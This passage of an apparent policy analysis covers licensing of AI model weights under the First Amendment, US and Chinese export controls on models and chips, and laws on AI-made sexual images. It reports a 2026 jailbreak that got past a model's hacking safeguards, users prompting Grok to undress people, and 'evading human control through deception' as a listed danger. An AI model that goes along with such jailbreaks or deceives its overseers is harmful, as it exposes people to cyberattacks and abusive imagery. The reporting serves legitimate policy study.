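Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher examine this proposal, which they call approval regulation. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but advise legislators to assume that it does. Even then, they argue, a licensing scheme could survive as an administrative prior restraint if it had four safeguards:

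- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The Ninth Circuit found that the encryption rules lacked several of these safeguards, in an opinion it later withdrew. Courts do not require all of the safeguards for content-neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech, but Mark and Scher warn that a safety test may not count as content-neutral. A regulator who checks whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is checking the content of text.

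An outright ban on publishing particular information is harder to defend. The government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That test comes from the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district judge nevertheless barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

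Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that the government's interest in licensing is compelling. In that case, an organisation wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a court could also accept a future danger from open weights as a reason to restrict them. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help given to listed groups or coordinated with them. It did not cover independent speech, and a developer who publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone.

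Promptness is another difficulty. Mark and Scher acknowledge that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A short deadline protects the developer but may expire before testers find the danger, as the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law could. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark's summary published with the paper, calls the analysis a starting point and notes that the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

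*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme while the legal status of weights remains unclear. This is prudent, because a court that later called weights speech would have less reason to strike down the whole scheme. But if the government must prove the danger each time, it may have to license a model whose risks its tests only partly reveal. Procedural protections also would not save a scheme that restricts too much speech.

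How much a lawsuit delays a law depends mostly on whether a judge suspends the law while the case is pending. New Jersey's law on printable gun files took effect in 2018 and remained in force during the litigation. In March 2026, according to LawAI, a judge refused to block a California law on disclosing AI training data, although he thought that xAI, the company challenging it, might eventually win.

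### Where the comparison fails

PGP, the Liberator files and model weights all cost almost nothing to copy, but the cost of making them varies widely. PGP began as one programmer's project, and a small group designed the Liberator. Reason's reporter printed a pistol frame from about $6 of plastic and, with an expert's help, assembled two working guns in a couple of hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million.

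Only a few organisations can spend that much, which makes a licence for weights more practical than one for gun files. A regulator can identify these companies before they release anything, and they have offices, investors and customers to lose. They are more like the browser makers of the 1990s, who obeyed the encryption rules, than like Zimmermann. This advantage does not extend to developers abroad, and it shrinks after release because anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune the weights and publish a new version.

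Weights also have far more lawful uses than a gun file. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to its customers. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. One service is a poor sample of all AI use, but the figure weakens Rozenshtein's 2024 argument that most people don't need published weights. Many people now use a model that a company other than its developer could host only because the weights were public.

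The Commerce Department could describe a gun file in one sentence because the file does one thing. An equivalent exception for weights would have to identify a dangerous model by its training compute or test results, and would cover every use of that model, including translation and repairing software. Weights are closer in this respect to encryption, where the government relaxed its controls once lawful users became too numerous and too important to keep waiting for licences.

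## Export rules for model weights and for access to models

The Commerce Department, which had kept printable gun files under export control, published an export rule for model weights in January 2025. The rule covered only weights that developers had kept private, and the department never enforced it. In June 2026, only three days after Anthropic released two new models, Commerce required the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use them, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Congress had considered bills on exporting AI models and on using American technology remotely, but had enacted neither.

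### A definition in 2023 and a decision to wait

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 defined the term "dual-use foundation model", and later American proposals borrowed the definition. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and be useful in many settings. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

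Applying that definition required testing a model first, so the order also set a temporary training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to report their training plans, safety tests and weight protections. They could still publish the weights. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

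The order also required Commerce to study open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published the results in July 2024. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

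If tests of a closed model revealed a danger, officials who followed this advice would have had only the few months of the open-weight lag to write a restriction.

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with support from both parties. It would have amended the main export statute to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems, and it listed much the same dangers as Biden's order. The committee approved the bill that month, but it lapsed in January 2025 without passing. Its sponsors had argued that the department lacked clear authority over AI systems, and opponents of the department's later actions could use that argument against it.

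### What became of entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of the framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt with how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also added model weights to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091.

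The entry covered weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting them anywhere in the world would require a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the entry excluded open-weight models. It also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

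The entry, the only American export entry ever written for model weights, therefore targeted theft and private transfer. A developer needed permission or an applicable exception to send its weights to a data centre in another country. Like the exclusion for published material, the entry did not control published weights, so it would not have stopped any open-weight release.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until a new BIS rule removing it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

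Specialists have misdated the rule's rescission. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. The error matters because 4E091 was still formally in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce did not use the entry. Using it would have revived a rule that the administration had blamed for stifling innovation, and the entry covered only the weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

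Since 19 November 2026 the control list has had no entry for model weights. An unlisted item generally needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain military or weapons uses, unless BIS tells the exporter otherwise.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked most hacking tasks, while Mythos went to a smaller group with some of those blocks removed. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

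Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and a breach could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

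Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone within hours, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. "Foreign person" covers nearly everyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal software may pass requests to a model automatically, so an American customer's account could include requests from its foreign employees.

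The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

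Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said the government had offered its evidence only orally. The company accepted that officials should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a process set out in statute.

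Outsiders could not tell who was right, because Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". If Anthropic was right about the other models, removing Fable did little to slow an attacker, who could have used one of them instead. The danger went well beyond the flaws in the demonstration if Sacks was right.

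Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and could let its own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained blocked, so the less restricted model came back before the one with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

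On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Neither side publicly explained how the company had dealt with the jailbreak.

### How one letter can impose a licence

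Commerce takes its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which its Export Administration Regulations put into practice. Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on several conditions:

1. **An item.** The regulations cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information necessary for developing, producing or using something, such as a design or a manufacturing method.
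2. **An export.** Sending the item out of the United States is an export. So is a "deemed export", which takes place when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague as having sent it to China. Separate provisions cover sending an item from one foreign country to another, or passing it on within one.
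3. **A licence requirement.** Usually this follows from an entry on the control list and the destination. It can also follow from the recipient or the intended use, even if the item is not on the list.

BIS normally creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule, often after inviting public comments. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

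Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Kessler told the House committee that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This explains how Commerce could act three days after a release. Members of both parties criticised the shortcut. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that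 he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein thought the order legally "plausible". He distinguished three things an export control on a model might cover: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and an employee who can open the file plainly receives it. The order could therefore lawfully require a licence for foreign engineers at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights. But this would not explain cutting off customers, who had only hosted access. Rozenshtein observed that a licence requirement might also do harm by excluding some of the researchers the company needed to repair the fault.

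The government has a better argument that the regulations cover some of Fable's answers. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a cyberattack tool that the regulations control, the answer might count as information necessary for developing that tool. The user would clearly have received the information, so the argument wouldn't require an unusually broad reading of "release".

Lutnick's letter did not adopt this theory. It put the licence requirement on the models and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes the related point that technology, as defined, has to be necessary for something else. Most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the harmful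 answers from the rest, which is what the two sides disputed.

BIS has long contradicted the third possibility, that any use of the model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau took the position that using software over the internet is not an export as long as the customer receives neither technology nor source code. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because a release has to reveal something. A Fable user sees the answer to a prompt and learns nothing directly about the weights.

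Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An expert can sometimes do that with great effort, but the regulations still expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation is also a better reason to restrict bulk questioning than to forbid a foreigner from asking one question.

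The order's geographical reach is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order required Anthropic to get a licence even for users in Canada or Japan. Though Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, it calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. Commerce could say that a Chinese agency might use an account in a third country, but most controlled technology carries a similar risk, and the regulations still name specific countries.

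The other ground, section 4817, helps the government because it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. If no such process had identified these models, or a category that includes them, the section offers weaker support.

Lutnick could not easily have avoided these problems by using a different statute. The emergency powers that authorize American sanctions cover more kinds of transaction, and the Treasury has used them to restrict cloud services to Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from those powers, and a model's answers may count as such materials.

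The order looks defensible as applied to foreign staff who could reach the weights, but doubtful as applied to ordinary customers. No court ruled on this before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Such lawsuits are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

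The order is still useful to the government despite these weaknesses. A few days earlier, Trump had set up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to officials before release. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer that expects such a letter may accept a request it could have refused, whether or not a court would uphold the letter.

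None of this would have worked if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, because the exclusion for published material would probably have covered them by the time the letter arrived. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips needed to train and run large models.

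### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. In 2023 BIS barred exports of chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it did not say whether renting out their computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

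The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to deal with this, would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, when BIS issued a rule on remote access anyway.

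The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer on that scale, the owner or operator needs permission. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

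The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough calculation shows how low that is. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would need

10^26 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

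or a little over ten years, to train a model to the level at which 4E091 would have applied. The rule therefore reaches developers far below the frontier, as well as companies that merely want to run a large model for their customers.

BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It had earlier advised the industry that the regulations did not cover supplying computing power, because the supplier sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. BIS now maintains that some rentals of computing power have required a licence since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on the earlier advice.

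The legal basis is nevertheless firmer than it was for the June order. The chips are physical goods that left the United States under its export rules, and Commerce has long controlled what foreign buyers do with such goods. BIS can describe a change of customer as a new transfer of the chips. A challenger would argue that the chips have not moved and that BIS is regulating a service. The unpassed bill supports the challenger only modestly, because Congress sometimes votes to clarify a power that an agency already has, and courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that did not pass.

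Politics inside the executive branch may have delayed the rule as much as the law did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

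| Date | Entry 4E091 | Order to Anthropic | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | By October 2023, when Biden's order described the danger | By the models' release on 9 June 2026 | Early 2020s, as chip exports to South-East Asia rose |
| Triggering incident | None | Report of a jailbreak, June 2026 | None |
| Enactment | No statute; agency rule of January 2025 | No new statute; letter of 12 June 2026 | No new statute; agency rule of November 2026 |
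| Entry into force | January 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| First enforceable duty | None; BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply | 12 June 2026, until 30 June | 19 November 2026 |

### China's draft export catalogue

China began to regulate exports of AI models in the same autumn. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports, 14 of them as outright prohibitions and 26 subject to licences. The ministry opened the draft to a month of comments. According to ChinaTalk (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights and the unpublished core technology of a large AI model, such as its source code and training methods, if the model met any one of three tests:

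- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level of ability, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten.

The first test uses the American threshold, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October; the largest had used about a fifth as much compute. Four Chinese models had met the second test, but developers could avoid it by designing slightly smaller models. The third test is the broadest and least predictable, because a developer could meet it when a competitor falls in the rankings. Those rankings could concern overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives, and the draft does not say whose rankings count.

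The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue replaces it, a company must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. Registration covers selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the additions were still a draft. The rule on foreign ownership came after Chinese authorities reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. With the registration requirement, Beijing could collect information about exports, and penalise companies that fail to register, before deciding which exports to license.

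The draft does not include ordinary use of a hosted model among its listed cases. A customer abroad who sends a question to a server in China obtains neither ownership nor a copy of the technology, so the draft appears not to cover hosted access unless the ministry extends it. By contrast, Lutnick's order mainly affected customers who would never have received the weights.

The Chinese draft also differs from American law on open weights. Entry 4E091 exempted open-weight models of any size, while the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public. A developer might therefore need a licence before publishing a new model that meets one of the tests, if posting a file publicly counts as exporting it. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases.

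For frontier models, the draft seems mainly intended to protect Chinese intellectual property rather than prevent misuse, although other entries deal with cyber capabilities. It could still affect misuse more than any of the American measures, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Weights that are public before the final catalogue takes effect will stay outside it, so a company with a large model nearly ready has good reason to publish early, which may make the draft counterproductive for safety in the short term.

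## Sexual images made with AI: from school incidents to statutes

By late 2026 Congress had passed a law on sexual images made with AI but none on exporting AI models. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, nineteen months after students at two American schools used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The Act punishes people who publish such pictures and requires platforms to remove them, but it does not regulate the models that produce them. Britain and the European Union went further in 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs.

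### Deepfakes before the federal law

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with machine learning. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Making such a video then took some skill and many pictures of the victim. Within a few years, "nudify" apps could produce a fake nude from a single ordinary photograph.

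Some states acted early. Virginia extended its intimate-image law to faked images in 2019, and California allowed victims to sue from 2020. They could build on laws against "revenge porn", meaning real intimate images published without the subject's consent. States had been passing such laws since about 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

Congress was slower to act, even on real pictures. Representative Jackie Speier proposed a federal offence in 2016, but her bill did not pass. In 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue in federal court, but the law did not make clear whether it covered fakes.

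### From two schools to Congress

In October 2023, students in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, took photographs from girls' social media profiles and ran them through nudify tools. In the Texas case, the resulting images stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company.

Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, and one post drew more than 47 million views before it came down. The images prompted a bill that would let victims of deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not. The school cases had more influence on the Take It Down Act, the bill that became law. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces it to public anger over those cases and to a hearing in June 2024 where the girls' families asked for federal action.

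Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill that month. The Senate passed it in December, too late for the House to act before the Congress ended, and Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 13 February and the House by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April. Trump signed it on 19 May.

### What the Act forbids and requires

The first part creates crimes, which took effect at once. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a faked intimate picture of a real person is a "digital forgery" if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

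- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the picture shows a child, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. The Act also covers real pictures and threats to publish.

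The second part applies to platforms and took effect on 19 May 2026. A covered platform is a public website or app that mainly carries its users' content, or one that regularly publishes intimate pictures without consent. When a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

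Both parts of the Act depend on publication. Someone who makes a fake of an adult and never publishes or threatens to publish it commits no offence under the Act. A company that runs a nudify app and sends each picture privately to its customer has probably not published anything. This is uncertain because the Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that one federal court, interpreting a different law, treated sending direct messages on Twitter as publishing.

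The offence is even less likely to cover a developer who releases an image model's weights, since the weights contain no picture of an identifiable person. A website where users share models might count as a covered platform, but a victim could only ask it to remove pictures, not models. The Act requires convicted publishers to forfeit property they used in the crime. That could include a computer with an image model on it, but forfeiture would take only that copy out of use.

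Regulating publication has the practical advantage that the rules apply no matter which model somebody used, as with DNA screening. But a victim can invoke the removal duty only once the picture is online.

### Over-removal and selective enforcement

Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a penalty if it leaves a picture up, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The user who posted the picture has no right under the Act to contest its removal. Platforms therefore face the least legal risk if they delete whatever anybody complains about. The exception for matters of public concern appears only in the criminal part of the Act, so a platform might have to remove a newsworthy picture that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing.

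Supporters answer that victims need pictures removed quickly. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* argues that the duty gives victims power over platforms that would otherwise leave harmful pictures online, and the nine months in Texas support this claim. The Act also requires a signed request and a statement of good-faith belief, which may discourage careless requests, but it sets no specific penalty for dishonest ones. Congress could have met much of the objection, with little harm to victims, by letting the user who posted a picture appeal while it stayed down.

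Court rulings only partly support the Act. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images, most of them under strict scrutiny. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the federal Act differs from those laws mainly in its removal duty.

Critics also feared selective enforcement, because Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The FTC could pursue platforms he disliked and leave his allies alone. So far there is little evidence either way. An FTC (2026) announcement lists 15 companies that its chairman reminded of the deadline, including Meta, Reddit and X. The agency then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America, but The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) describes the recipients as unnamed, so outsiders cannot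 judge whether the agency chose them fairly. In late September the agency was still inviting complaints through its page *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have fined any platform by then.

### Grok and a law that Britain had not switched on

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network X. In 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the start of 2026, users began replying to photographs of women on X with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results publicly. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reported thousands of these images within weeks, including some of children. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) later reported millions. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok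 from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use to these victims. Its duties for platforms would not take effect for another four months, and an ordinary swimsuit picture probably falls outside its definition of an intimate image, as The National Law Review explains.

Britain already punished sharing such images. In June 2025 Parliament had also made it a crime to create or request such an image of an adult without consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that critics accused them of acting too slowly. Ministers signed the necessary order on 15 January 2026, and the offence took effect on 6 February, according to The Independent's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*. The outcry over Grok ended a delay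 of more than seven months that began after Parliament had passed the law.

The Grok case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that the regulator Ofcom could investigate Grok because it was part of a social network, but that the Act might not have covered a standalone chatbot. The government promised an amendment to close the gap.

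### Bans that reach the tool

Britain then banned the tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering "a thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", wording broad enough to cover model weights.

Whether a model is covered depends on its apparent purpose. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied it for this use. Somebody who fine-tunes an image model to undress people and posts the weights would very likely commit the offence. The developer of the underlying general model has a much better case, because it could dispute the purpose or prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.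 Hosting companies are not liable if they do not know what a user has uploaded and remove it promptly once they find out.

Having such a tool is not an offence unless it makes sexual images of children. A separate section of the Act punishes making, possessing or supplying tools of that kind with up to five years in prison, but ministers had not brought that section into force by July 2026.

A letter to the House of Lords by Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, attributes the wider ban to the government's December 2025 strategy on violence against women and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin. The ban did not originate with Grok, though Grok may have helped it through Parliament.

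The link to Grok is stronger in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* records that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on these tools, and that members of the European Parliament and several governments added one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

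The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is less sweeping. It allows companies to develop the technical ability to make such images. But they may not put an AI system on the market if they intend it to produce intimate images without consent or sexual images of children, or if it foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden images.

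An open-weight release can fall under the ban, because the regulation mentions open-source releases when it discusses how a company should correct failures. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". A developer could therefore be liable if a reworded prompt defeats the safeguards, but has a reasonable defence if they fail only after fine-tuning. A developer who publishes only weights could also argue that a model is not yet a "system", which under the AI Act needs further parts such as a user interface. The Commission's guidelines were still in draft when the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

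The ban also excludes some of the images that led to it. The Grok pictures included a fake of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The regulation applies only to images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so an ordinary bikini picture is not covered.

Companies that violate the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, UA.News reports, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators meant to act against them.

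### Why Congress acted on this danger

| Date | TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK creation offence | UK tool offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Triggering incident | School cases, October 2023 | None for the text; Grok, January 2026, for bringing it into force | None | Grok, January 2026 |
| Enactment | 19 May 2025 | June 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
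| Entry into force | 19 May 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| First enforceable duty | 19 May 2025 for people who publish; 19 May 2026 for platforms | 6 February 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Nineteen months is not especially fast for Congress, which took eight months after the elixir deaths and about fourteen after the publicity over the 414s. Platforms had no duty to remove anything until 31 months after the school cases. The Act looks quick mainly in comparison with the response to other AI dangers, since no comparable federal statute covers models that help with hacking or biological weapons.

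The victims partly explain why the Take It Down Act passed. The two girls and their families could describe to senators what had happened, and any parent could imagine it. But victims alone were not enough, since Speier's bill also had identifiable victims and failed. In 2025 the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and her husband's party controlled both chambers. DNA screening, by contrast, has political support but no victims, and Congress has not made it compulsory.

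The narrowness of the offence also mattered, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to publish a fake nude of an unwilling person. Congress could simply ban it, as Japan did with sarin. Congress also borrowed its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law on civil suits.

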